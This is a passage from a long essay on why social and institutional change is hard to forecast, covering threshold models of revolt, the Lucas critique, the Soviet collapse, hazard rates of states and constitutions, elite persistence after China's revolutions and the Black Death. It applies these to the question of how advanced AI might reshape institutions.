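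Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen *if* certain conditions hold. He objected to unconditional forecasts of where a whole society is heading, and he took Marxism as a leading example. Some of Marx's defenders reply that Marx described tendencies, which other forces might offset. If they are right, Popper misclassified Marxism, but his argument against unconditional prediction is unaffected, as Mises Wire notes. The argument matters more if AI systems come to do much of the world's research, because events in 2050 would then depend more on knowledge that nobody has now.

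Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, made a narrower argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). He described someone in the Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the predictor must describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so invents it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires having the concept. Historians can still explain the invention afterwards.

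A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by describing what the new thing will do. The Stone Age predictor could have said that two people would soon move loads that then took ten. This works less well for institutions, whose effects depend on their details. Someone in 1500 might have guessed that merchants would find better ways to share risk, but could hardly have foreseen the limited-liability company or its effects on who owns industry.

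MacIntyre's argument therefore rules out forecasts that specify the content of a truly new institution. It also makes it hard to apply the formula that adds up outcomes over possible institutional states, because nobody can list states that nobody has thought of. One remedy is to include "some arrangement not yet described" as a state. If that state gets a probability of 0.1, the final forecast can vary by at most ten percentage points, however little we know about what would happen under it. Choosing that probability is harder, and MacIntyre's argument doesn't help with it.

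MacIntyre also thought that much of social life is predictable. People keep to timetables, and statistical regularities such as more colds in winter hold even where nobody understands the cause. But he denied that social scientists had found laws like those of physics. One of the generalisations he discussed was James Davies's claim that revolutions break out when a long improvement in living conditions is followed by a sharp reversal. Social scientists keep this generalisation despite counterexamples because they take it to hold only for the most part.

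### Hidden opinions and thresholds

A revolt can surprise nearly everyone even though it needs no new knowledge or concept. Granovetter (1978) gave one reason in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting alone. The person with threshold 1 joins, which makes two protesters, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well. Eventually all 100 are protesting.

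If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first protester still starts shouting, but nobody else will join just one person, and the revolt ends there. The two crowds would look almost identical in an opinion poll, but a newspaper would describe one as a mass uprising and the other as a lone troublemaker in front of a calm public.

Granovetter expressed the process as an equation. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd protesting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then:

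*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Participation stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Small changes in thresholds can transform the outcome even without the artificial spacing of the first example. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 12.2, the equation gives a protest of five or six people in a hundred. If the standard deviation is 12.3, it gives a protest of nearly everyone. No survey could measure thresholds precisely enough to distinguish the two cases.

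Timur Kuran, an economist, added a reason why even a rough measurement is difficult. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) he distinguished the political preference people hold privately from the one they express in public. In his model, a person weighs two things when choosing a side. One is reputation, since each side rewards its supporters and can reward them more as it grows. The other is the discomfort of professing something one does not believe. If *x* is a person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and *S* is the opposition's expected share of public support, the person sides with the opposition when:

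*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* and *f* are the reputational gains from backing the opposition and the government, respectively, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. (This *F* is unrelated to Granovetter's.) When *S* is small, even people who dislike the government may support it in public. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can lead a few of them to switch sides publicly. That raises *S* and leads others to switch, although nobody's private opinion has changed.

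Kuran applied this to Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. In December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. Khomeini and his aides had strong reasons to want an accurate forecast, and they had better access to the opposition than any foreign analyst. *Now out of Never* (1991) extended the argument to the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, where governments had looked invincible because people who privately despised them showed loyalty in public.

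Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found a serious weakness in the threshold argument. Granovetter assumed that people obey their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko instead gave each person a probability of joining that rises with participation:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.2(*T* − *L*)))

*T* is the person's threshold and *L* is the percentage already taking part. In the altered crowd, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one protester now has a 45% chance of joining at each step, so the protest can still grow without the missing person.

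They then drew 100 random crowds of 100 people from the bell curve with a spread of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, protest became near-universal in a quarter of the crowds and failed in the rest. When individuals behaved a little randomly, participation approached 100% in almost every crowd within 25 steps. Crowds of 1,000 reached that level in about ten steps, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. A large and discontented population can thus be easier to forecast than Granovetter's example suggests, if its members behave a little erratically.

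This result applies to populations in which many people are ready to act. Where enthusiasm was weaker, individual randomness made some outcomes less predictable, because a few people acting out of character occasionally started a revolt that would otherwise have had no instigators. The simulated steps also have no fixed length, so a government that knew a revolt would spread within 25 steps still wouldn't know whether that meant a week or ten years.

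The threshold argument therefore rules out confident forecasts of a particular uprising based on average opinion or public loyalty, but it still allows forecasts of which conditions make uprisings more likely. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation and reproduced the rare but sweeping cascades he described. It then varied how much citizens know about the wider population's views to see when cascades become more likely.

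### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike weather forecasts, social forecasts can change what they predict by changing what people do. The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 and illustrated it with a financially sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money. A forecast can also defeat itself. *Large predictions in history* gives the example of rising seas. Scientists may correctly predict that the water will threaten coastal cities, but the cities' fate depends on whether people retreat, build barriers or try to reverse the warming.

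Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published social forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. Suppose a forecaster publishes probability *p*, and people's reactions then make the true probability *g*(*p*). The forecast is accurate if the forecaster finds a value where *g*(*p*) = *p*. If *g* changes smoothly, at least one such value must exist.

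Legislators might do more to keep a public pension fund from running out of money the more alarming the published forecast is. In an invented example, the true risk after a forecast *p* is published is *g*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 60% would prompt enough action to lower the risk to 30%. A forecast of 40% would lower it to 40%, which matches the forecast, so that is the figure to publish.

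The forecaster still has to know how people will react, which may be harder to predict than the original event. Reactions may also change abruptly at a threshold. If legislators ignore any forecast below 50%, leaving the risk at 70%, but respond to a forecast of 50% or more with a rescue that lowers the risk to 20%, no published forecast is accurate. In Merton's bank, there may be two accurate forecasts, and whoever publishes one partly chooses the outcome. Depositors who hear that the risk is 2% stay calm and it remains 2%, but if they hear 95%, they start a run that raises it to 95%.

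This argument applies only to forecasts that reach people who can affect the result. Most of the forecasts in Tetlock's study stayed in his files, but forecasts about AI reach legislators, investors and laboratory heads. A prediction that a few companies will gain control of the economy could lead legislators to pass new competition law or investors to back the expected winners.

### When the rules change

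Popper left room for conditional predictions, but the economist Robert Lucas showed in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) how these can fail too. Forecasters usually estimate relationships from past data, which reflect choices people made under the policies of their time. A new policy can change those choices, and so change the relationships the forecast relies on.

The standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment equals 6% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

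*u* = 6 − 0.5(*π* − *π*ᵉ)

*π* is actual inflation and *π*ᵉ is expected inflation. Suppose inflation varies randomly around 2% and everyone expects 2%. An economist studying this period will find that 5% inflation goes with 4.5% unemployment. A government might then aim for 5% inflation permanently, but once people expect it, unemployment returns to 6%. The economist measured the relationship correctly, but it held only under the old policy.

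Conditional forecasts about AI can have the same error. In the earlier example, one could estimate the chance of a tax on AI profits if unemployment passes 15% from how democracies treated the unemployed in the 20th century. But those governments relied heavily on wage taxes, and workers could put pressure on them by striking. If AI did most of the work, both conditions would change, and high unemployment might no longer lead to generous benefits. The historical relationship could fail even if researchers had measured it perfectly.

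Lucas proposed basing forecasts on things that a new policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. AI changes the technology, so only half of that remedy is available here. Another economist, Christopher Sims, argued in 1982 that most policy decisions are ordinary variation within an established pattern, so old relationships usually remain useful. His argument works well for next year's interest rate but less well for the replacement of most paid work. Lucas's critique rules out applying an estimate from one set of institutions to another without a reason to think that people will respond in the same way, but it doesn't prove that any particular relationship will fail.

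### The Soviet collapse

In 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, virtually all Western specialists expected his reforms to stay within the Communist system. Lipset and Bence (1994) reviewed these specialists' writings in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*. Optimists such as Archie Brown thought significant reform was possible but considered it unrealistic to judge change by whether it produced a full market economy, while sceptics expected less. By the end of 1991 the Communist Party had lost power and the Soviet Union had broken into 15 states.

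William Odom, an American general and one of the sceptics, judged that if Gorbachev wanted fundamental change, his chances of controlling it were virtually nil. That forecast was right, but Odom inferred from it that Gorbachev must have had a more limited aim, since no sensible leader would start something so dangerous. *Predictions*, though generally doubtful about social forecasting, accepts that we can often reason rigorously about what powerful people will do, given their aims and beliefs. Odom reasoned this way and reached the wrong conclusion because he misjudged what Gorbachev was willing to risk.

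A minority of observers did better at anticipating the Soviet collapse. Six of the 14 chapters in a 1969 book edited by Zbigniew Brzezinski treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, argued in 1970 that the regime was decaying, that a fall in living standards would cause violent anger, and that the regime could not contain nationalism indefinitely. He expected a breakdown in the 1980s, brought about by a war with China that never happened. Even the CIA's failure to foresee the collapse is disputed. *The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest, argues that the agency did foresee it.

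The sociologist Randall Collins made the forecast with the most explicit theory. He presented it in 1980 and published it in 1986 as *The future decline of the Russian Empire*, after journals had resisted it. He defined a state's power as its ability to bring more military force than any rival to any point within its borders. In *Geopolitical Conditions of Internationalism, Human Rights, and World Law*, Collins names three conditions that largely determine this power: an advantage in resources, a "marchland" position and the avoidance of overextension. A marchland state lies at the edge of a region, with few enemies behind it. Russia had long benefited from such a position, but by 1980 the Soviet Union had rivals on several sides and a border too long to defend. Collins predicted that central power would break down and that Moscow would lose the Baltic republics, Ukraine, the Caucasus and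 Central Asia.

It lost all of them. Collins's timing is harder to judge because accounts of his forecast differ. Lipset and Bence quote him as saying that extensive decline would become very likely before the 21st century. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017) describes the forecast as a collapse within 30 to 50 years, which would mean between 2010 and 2030. Collins was right on the first account, but on the second the collapse came about two decades early.

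Collins's explanation may also have been wrong or incomplete. Tsirel thinks economic failure mattered more than borders, especially because Marxist theory required socialism to win the economic contest. Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, agreed that Collins had predicted the event but suspected that luck played some part. One correct forecast can't show that the theory behind it was right, since a mistaken theory can also produce one.

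Some of the five arguments explain the specialists' failure better than others. Popper's explains little, because the collapse did not depend on any scientific discovery that was unforeseeable in 1980. The collapse also required no radically new concept, since nationalism, contested elections and secession were all familiar. Kuran's argument explains much more, especially about the crowds of 1989. It explains less about the final break-up of 1991, when leaders of the republics made many of the decisive choices.

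The Lucas critique also explains a good deal. Soviet leaders had used force to preserve Communist rule in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. A forecaster who studied those cases would have concluded that large protests in Eastern Europe end in military defeat. Gorbachev dropped the policy, which made protesting less risky, and the old pattern failed within months. Reflexivity probably also contributed. Gorbachev responded to signs of decline with reforms that weakened the system he meant to save. Forecasts that Communist rule was permanent may have helped preserve it by discouraging opponents, though nobody has measured how much.

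### Forecasting strain without the date

The sociologist Daniel Bell, whom Lipset and Bence quote, separated changes that build up over years from changes that rulers decide on. He thought social scientists could chart the first kind, such as slowing economic growth, but would often fail to predict the second. On this view, the specialists were not at fault for missing Gorbachev's decisions. Lipset and Bence instead blame them for describing the Soviet Union in a way that left no room for collapse.

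Evidence of Soviet strain was available. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality was rising and adult life expectancy falling, a combination found in no other industrialised country. Meanwhile the accepted estimate, which the CIA shared, put Soviet output at about 60% of America's, which later proved far too high. The historian Moshe Lewin saw in 1987 that an educated, urban population was pressing against political institutions built to rule peasants, but he predicted the political outcome no better than his colleagues did.

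An analyst can be right that a regime is under strain and still be able to say little about when it will fall. Suppose the analyst knows that the regime has a 5% chance of falling each year. The chance that it falls within 20 years is 64%, so a forecast of collapse over that period is worth making. But the middle 80% of possible dates runs from about two years away to 45. Even someone who knew the yearly risk exactly could not have named 1991 as the year the Soviet Union would collapse. An analyst who gives a narrow range of dates is claiming to know much more than that the regime is under strain.

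The Soviet case can't show how often strain leads to collapse, because people went back to study the Soviet Union's warning signs after it fell. Kuran warns that a revolution exposes so many hidden conflicts that almost any theory will seem to explain it afterwards. A fair test would also count strained regimes that survived. North Korea, for example, survived the loss of Soviet support in the early 1990s and the severe famine that followed, although many analysts expected it to collapse.

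Collins has since made a second forecast, about technology and work. In *Does Capitalism Have a Future?* (2013), written with four other scholars, he argued that rising productivity would leave half or more of workers without jobs, and that this would bring capitalism down. He considered five ways of creating enough jobs and rejected them all. Tsirel regards the forecast as more a warning than a prediction, and objects that Collins overlooked work that depends on personal contact. Medicine alone grew from 5% to 17.5% of the American economy in about 50 years. Whether such work could absorb people displaced by AI depends on how much of it AI can do, and on how much patients and other customers will pay to deal with a person.

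## How long institutions last, and what survives upheaval

Even when forecasters cannot predict when an institution will fail, they can look up how often similar ones have failed. Researchers have compiled lifespans for hundreds of premodern states and national constitutions, and the constitutions did not last nearly as long. The social order around an institution can survive its failure. In China, the grandchildren of landlords who lost their land in the revolution now earn more than other rural people of their generation. Economists disagree about how common such persistence is.

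### Hazard rates and survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of a group of institutions still exists at each age. It drops quickly where the hazard rate, the risk that a surviving institution ends in the next year, is high. With a constant hazard of 0.4% a year, about 4% of institutions end within ten years and 18% within fifty. At 4% a year, about 34% end within ten years and 87% within fifty. Half are gone after 173 years in the first case and after 17 in the second. The tenfold rise in the hazard increases the ten-year risk more than eightfold but the fifty-year risk less than fivefold.

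Many institutions have not ended yet, which makes their hazard harder to estimate. Germany's constitution, for example, dates from 1949 and is still in force. Statisticians count it as a survivor at every age up to 77, its present age, and then drop it from the calculation for later ages. Leaving it out entirely, or treating 77 as its final lifespan, would make constitutions look too short-lived.

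### Do states become more fragile with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis to premodern states. In its main dataset of 324 states, the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. A second database, Seshat, showed a similar pattern in 291 political units, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps climbing with age, so almost nobody lives much beyond 100. A state that gets past its second century faces a high but steady risk, and a few last for a very long time.

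The result depends on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which describes the study's main database, defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources by force from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. The database uses the start and end dates historians generally accept, which mark large changes in a state's form, function or sovereignty. Rome's change from republic to empire counts as an ending, and so does a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Many of these endings were therefore changes of regime in a state that went on governing.

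The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which hosts the database, also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. It advises researchers to run their analysis on every version. A forecaster who reads the published curve as the risk of social collapse will overestimate that risk, because the database does not yet distinguish collapses from changes of ruler.

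Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why states might weaken with age, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few at others' expense. Lifespans alone cannot show which is responsible. Some separate evidence comes from the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. According to Resilience, each recovery was slower than the one before, which is a common sign that a system is losing resilience. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated agrarian states on a computer and obtained lifespans of about 200 years from a different cause. The population grew until the elite outnumbered the positions available to them, and the resulting competition destroyed the state. Neighbours annexed most of the simulated states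 before this could happen.

An earlier study of 42 ancient empires by Samuel Arbesman found no ageing, meaning that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer result comes from a much larger sample, but it doesn't settle the matter because the data have a gap that could produce the appearance of ageing.

Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that short-lived states are easy to miss. They leave few remains, and historians may classify them as uprisings. Researchers mostly sampled the Seshat data at intervals of 100 years, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates could drop out. Wand assumed that every state faces the same constant hazard *λ*ₛ, and that the chance of a state entering the database rises with its lifespan *t* at a rate *λ*ₚ. The number of recorded states with lifespan *t* is then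 proportional to:

exp(−*λ*ₛ*t*) × [1 − exp(−*λ*ₚ*t*)]

Suppose the true hazard is 0.5% a year at every age and *λ*ₚ is 0.01. A third of all states then go unrecorded, most of them short-lived. The average lifespan of recorded states is 267 years, compared with 200 for all states. Among recorded states, the hazard appears to rise from about 0.25% at age 50 to 0.45% at age 200, even though the true hazard is constant.

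Wand fitted this model to both databases and compared it with the ageing model using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The ageing model scored better by a negligible 1.1 points on Kemp's data and by slightly more on the Seshat data. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, but the two models fit the lifespans about equally well.

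Both models give old states a roughly constant risk, so they differ mainly in the risk they give young ones. Most of today's states became independent after 1945, so gaps in historians' records affect the estimates for most of the world. A larger database does not necessarily help. *Cliopatria* plots the size and duration of nearly 700 large polities and finds that most lasted only a few centuries, regardless of size, but the comparison leaves out any polity that lasted less than 50 years.

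### Constitutions and the choice of level

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, estimated that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. Thomas Jefferson, who thought the dead should not rule the living, had proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years. An earlier report on the same project, *Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, 2007), gave average lifespans of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 years in Latin America.

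These lifespans can be turned into rough risks by assuming a constant hazard.

| Institution | Yearly hazard | Ends within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern state, average life 200 years | 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| National constitution, half ending by year 19 | 3.6% | 31% | 52% | 84% |
| Latin American constitution, average life 12.4 years | 8% | 57% | 81% | 98% |

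Two forecasters could both use the historical record of political institutions, make no arithmetic mistakes, and arrive at 10% and 52% for the next 20 years because they were answering questions about different levels of institution.

A state or regime can also outlast its constitution. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* points to France's frequent changes of constitution, all of which the French state survived. China has adopted four constitutions since 1954, all under Communist Party rule, so it would have been wrong to treat any of the three replacements as a change of regime.

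The hazard can also change with age in different ways at each level. Tom Ginsburg speaks of "a lot of infant mortality" among constitutions, which fits poorly with the idea that young institutions are the safest. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long African political systems last, found a U-shaped hazard in some countries, with risk that was high at first, then steady, and rose again later. Economists who study firms have argued that risk rises with age, but the lifespans of Italian, Spanish and French firms are close to what a constant hazard would produce, as *The mortality of companies* notes. A forecaster therefore has no general law of institutional ageing to apply to central banks or property codes.

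An institution's chance of surviving depends partly on its design. Elkins and colleagues found that social and political crises endanger constitutions but that certain features help them survive. A blog post, *Book Review* (2009), lists these features as an inclusive process of drafting and ratification, flexible procedures for amendment or interpretation, and detailed, wide-ranging text. The American constitution has none of them, since a propertied elite drafted a short document that is very hard to amend. Yet it has lasted since 1789, and Elkins and colleagues treat it as an outlier. Americans who judge other constitutions by their own may therefore expect far too much of them.

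### Which past cases to count

An institution's age is evidence of how durable it is. Suppose half of all new constitutions have a constant 10% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1% chance. The average risk in the first year is 5.5%. After 20 years most of the fragile ones have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 2.2%, although no constitution has become any stronger. A forecaster who applied the average for new constitutions to Germany's would ignore the 77 years it has already lasted.

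A narrower reference class would include only old constitutions in rich democracies. Few of these have failed, so the estimated hazard would be low but uncertain. If 50 of them had each lasted another 20 years, that would be 1,000 constitution-years without a failure. Even if the true hazard were 0.3% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures over that many constitution-years. This calculation also assumes that constitutions fail independently, which overstates the evidence because neighbouring countries often face the same wars and depressions.

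These rates also depend on the period they cover. Conquest ended many premodern states, but Tanisha Fazal showed in *State Death* (2007) that the violent elimination of whole states became rare after 1945. Forecasters have more reason to discount the premodern record if they believe the norm against conquest will last than if they think it depends on the present balance of power. All of these rates come from a world without transformative AI, so they can serve only as starting points.

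A forecaster can calculate an estimate from each of several defensible reference classes before settling on a number. If the estimates range from 2% to 50%, reporting only their average would hide that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of reference class.

### The old elite after China's revolutions

Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, China's Communists changed the regime, the constitution, property law and access to education. They also tried to destroy the old class order. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) studied how far they succeeded.

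In China's land reform of 1947 to 1953, local committees first labelled each rural household as landlord, rich peasant, middle peasant, poor peasant or hired labourer, mainly by how much land it held. They then took land and tools from the landlords and rich peasants, about 6% of the rural population, and gave them to the other groups. The 1954 constitution abolished private ownership of land, so a family that had hidden some of its property could no longer legally claim it. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, the authorities shut almost all senior high schools and colleges for two years and most universities until 1972. Admission to the courses that continued depended largely on class labels, which put the old elite at a disadvantage.

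Alesina and colleagues relied mainly on county archives and a 2010 national survey. The archives gave the distribution of land just before and after the reform in 639 counties. The survey asked people which label their family had received, which identified the descendants of landlords and rich peasants among 26,400 rural adults. Children had inherited the labels from their fathers, and lying about them had been difficult. In 94% of surveyed households, every member separately reported the same label.

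| Generation | Born | Number in the survey | The old elite compared with other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents | Before 1940 | 1,396 | Landlords had owned about six times as much land as poor peasants |
| Parents | 1940–1965 | 10,430 | No more land, and if anything less schooling |
| Children | 1966–1990 | 9,844 | 16% more income and over 11% more years of schooling |

The land reform lowered the average county's Gini coefficient for land from 0.5 to about 0.1, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one owner has everything. In about two thirds of the counties, landlords ended up with slightly less land per person than poor peasants. The revolution leveled wealth, but its effect on relative status lasted only one generation.

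Alesina and colleagues estimated the grandchildren's income advantage at 17% in their April 2020 draft and at 16% in the March 2021 revision used here. The difference does not affect the argument.

Alesina and colleagues considered several explanations for the families' recovery. Hidden land is unlikely because of the 1954 abolition, and the old elite went hungry more often than others in the famine of 1959 to 1961, which suggests that they had few reserves. The researchers also found that neither selective killing nor selective migration was likely to explain the result.

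Alesina and colleagues found better evidence that families passed on skills and values at home. Descendants of the old elite do better on reading tests than others with the same schooling, are more likely to think that effort matters for success, and work longer hours. These differences in attitudes and behaviour are much larger among people who live with their parents, and absent among those whose parents died early. Kinship seems to have helped as well, since the old elite recovered more in counties with strong clans, which the researchers measured by how concentrated surnames were. In the same counties, families of Communist Party members had a smaller income advantage.

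A person in China with elite grandparents had a 14.5% chance of being in the top tenth by income, compared with 10% if ancestry made no difference. Alesina and colleagues estimate the comparable figure at 14.1% for the United States and 11.1% for Canada, though they had to extrapolate those from two generations. Most grandchildren of landlords are therefore not in the top tenth, and China after two revolutions looks about as mobile as the United States.

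The recovery also needed new institutions. The government restored competitive university entrance exams in 1977 and began to allow private business the following year. Without those reforms, literacy and long working hours might have helped the old elite's grandchildren much less. The study shows that families kept an advantage through a period when they could hardly use it. It gives less reason to expect the same recovery if markets had never reopened, or if AI made most human skills worth little.

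Other upheavals have had similar results. White Southern families who lost their wealth in slaves after the American Civil War fell far behind families who had been equally rich but owned fewer slaves, yet Ager, Boustan and Eriksson found that the sons of those who fell behind had almost entirely caught up by 1900. But families cannot pass on skills and connections if their members have been murdered, and Alesina and colleagues cite evidence that the Holocaust did lasting economic damage to the parts of Soviet Russia where it took place.

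### Why patterns persist and why they break

Family transmission explains how a group can keep an advantage without help from formal institutions. Social scientists have other explanations for why the institutions themselves persist.

One reason institutions last is increasing returns, meaning that an arrangement becomes more valuable to its users as more people adopt it. The political scientist Paul Pierson illustrated this in 2000 with an urn containing one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, red's share rises from a half to two thirds. By the hundredth draw, one more ball changes the share by less than a percentage point. The share nearly always stabilises, but before the first draw every final share is equally likely.

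State pensions often show increasing returns, becoming harder to abolish as they mature and more people have a claim. Where today's workers pay for today's pensioners, switching to private savings would require one generation to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. Given increasing returns, a forecaster would expect established institutions to resist change and new ones to depend heavily on early, partly accidental choices.

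A second explanation is that elites rebuild their position after a reform. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) models this by separating formal political power, which comes from the constitution, from informal power, which comes from money, organisation and force. When democracy reduces an elite's formal power, the elite has more reason to spend on lobbying, bribery or armed supporters. In the simplest version of the model, this spending completely cancels the reform's effect. Southern planters, a standard example, lost their slaves but kept most of their land, and used violence and restrictive laws to keep Black workers poor and away from the polls. In such cases, forecasters who correctly predict a constitutional change can still misjudge who will benefit.

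Institutional breaks require a different explanation. Many political scientists use the term critical juncture for a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to have lasting effects. Wars, depressions and epidemics can create one. Periods when change was possible but did not happen also matter, as do strained regimes that survived. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen argued in 2007 that such periods should count as critical junctures too.

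### The Black Death in western and eastern Europe

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 suggests that the size of a shock is a poor guide to how institutions will change. It killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within a few years, which made workers scarce. In England, Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but many employers paid more, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, serfdom later became harsher. Polish laws of 1496 and 1520 restricted peasants' right to leave and required them to work on their lords' land. Russia's law code of 1649 removed the time limit for lords to recover runaway peasants.

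Economists have used the scarcity of labour to explain both peasants' freedom and their serfdom. Some argue that lords competed for scarce workers, who could therefore bargain for wages and freedom. Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that where land was abundant and labour scarce, landowners had to bind peasants by law, since free peasants would have left to farm for themselves. He recognised that scarcity alone could not explain serfdom, because the government also had to be willing to enforce it.

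Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky combined the two effects in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). Labor scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, which gives a lord more reason to use force. It also raises what the worker could earn elsewhere, which makes force less profitable. Whether scarcity leads to more coercion depends on which effect is larger.

The same shock can make coercion more or less profitable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before the plague, a serf's labour is worth 10 to his lord and keeping him from leaving costs 8, so the lord gains 2 from coercion. The plague raises the value of the serf's labour to 15. If nearby towns take in runaways and other lords offer them land, the cost of holding him may rise to 17, and the lord would lose 2. If lords instead agree to return each other's runaways, the cost may rise only to 9, and the lord would gain 6.

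Historians disagree about why western and eastern lords faced different conditions. Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western peasants had stronger village communities, which had already won rights from their lords. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), used the plague as a leading example of a critical juncture, when small existing differences grow into large ones. Their account is plausible but hard to test, because any two regions differ in many small ways and a historian who knows the outcome can pick the ones that fit. Catalonia doesn't fit a simple contrast between west and east, because its lords also tightened serfdom after the plague. A settlement freed the peasants there only in 1486, after long revolts.

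The comparison may be weaker than textbooks suggest. Poland's restrictive laws came about 150 years after the plague, and growing grain exports to western Europe gave lords a separate reason to want forced labour. The plague may also have killed fewer people in much of Poland and the Baltic, in which case the two halves of Europe did not respond in opposite ways to the same shock. In 2022 Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen from 19 present-day countries to trace changes in farming. They found that farming held steady or grew in much of that area, while it declined sharply in other regions, including parts of France and Scandinavia.

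Someone in 1350 who knew the Black Death's toll could have predicted pressure for higher wages. Predicting what would happen to serfdom also required knowing whether lords would cooperate with each other, whether towns would shelter runaways and whether rulers would enforce the law. Advanced AI might make labour abundant instead of scarce, but forecasting workers' rights would still require knowing who could enforce which rules.

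### Kelly's criticism of persistence studies

Many economists have claimed much longer persistence than three generations. They compare places today with the same places centuries ago, and have linked present African poverty to the slave trade and support for the Nazis to medieval pogroms. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) argue that the statistics behind many such claims are unreliable, a criticism Morgan Kelly first circulated in 2019.

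Persistence studies usually report a *t* statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value of about 2 or more would be unusual if there were no effect, and these studies often report 4 or 5. The statistic is unreliable if researchers treat neighbouring places as independent when they resemble each other. Many variables also follow broad geographical trends. In Italy, for instance, almost any two variables that change from north to south will correlate.

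Conley and Kelly demonstrated the problem with 250 imaginary towns scattered over a square. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value, both random but similar to those of nearby towns. The two values were unrelated, so only about 5% of simulations should have produced a *t* statistic above 2 in either direction, but 38% did, and 8% produced one above 4. Neighbouring towns were so similar that, for estimating an average, the 250 towns carried about as much information as 12 independent ones.

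They then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies. Their method removes broad geographical patterns, then groups the places into a few large clusters, usually four, to allow for resemblance between neighbours. Most of the original studies had reported results that chance would produce at most about once in a thousand times. After the correction, two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. If none of the effects were real, chance would produce about one or two results at the 5% level. In two thirds of the studies, the estimated effect had the opposite sign in at least one cluster.

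Defenders of persistence research still have a reasonable case. Conley and Kelly themselves stress that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent, and that one weak regression does not discredit a whole paper. A test based on four clusters has little power to detect real effects. Removing geographical patterns may also remove part of what historians want to explain. If colonial rule made an entire region poor, a comparison within that region will miss most of the damage. Conley and Kelly would answer that the data then cannot distinguish the effect of history from that of everything else that varies by place. They conclude that the legacy of the past could be overwhelming or trivial.

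The Chinese study mainly compares families, who may live in the same county, so this problem affects it less. Its evidence on clans is more vulnerable, because counties with strong clans may lie close together and share other features that helped the old elite recover, such as richer soil or earlier access to trade. A forecaster can therefore put more trust in the finding that the landlords' grandchildren did better than in the claim that clan networks helped them do so.

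## From capability to use: predicting deployment

Unlike a plague, AI affects workers, courts and governments mostly through people who decide to use it, so a forecaster has to estimate how quickly a working system will come into widespread use. Some researchers expect institutions to spread adoption over decades, while others expect competition to overcome most of the delay.

### The steps between a working system and widespread use

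| Step | What has to happen | Institutions that can speed or slow it |
|---|---|---|
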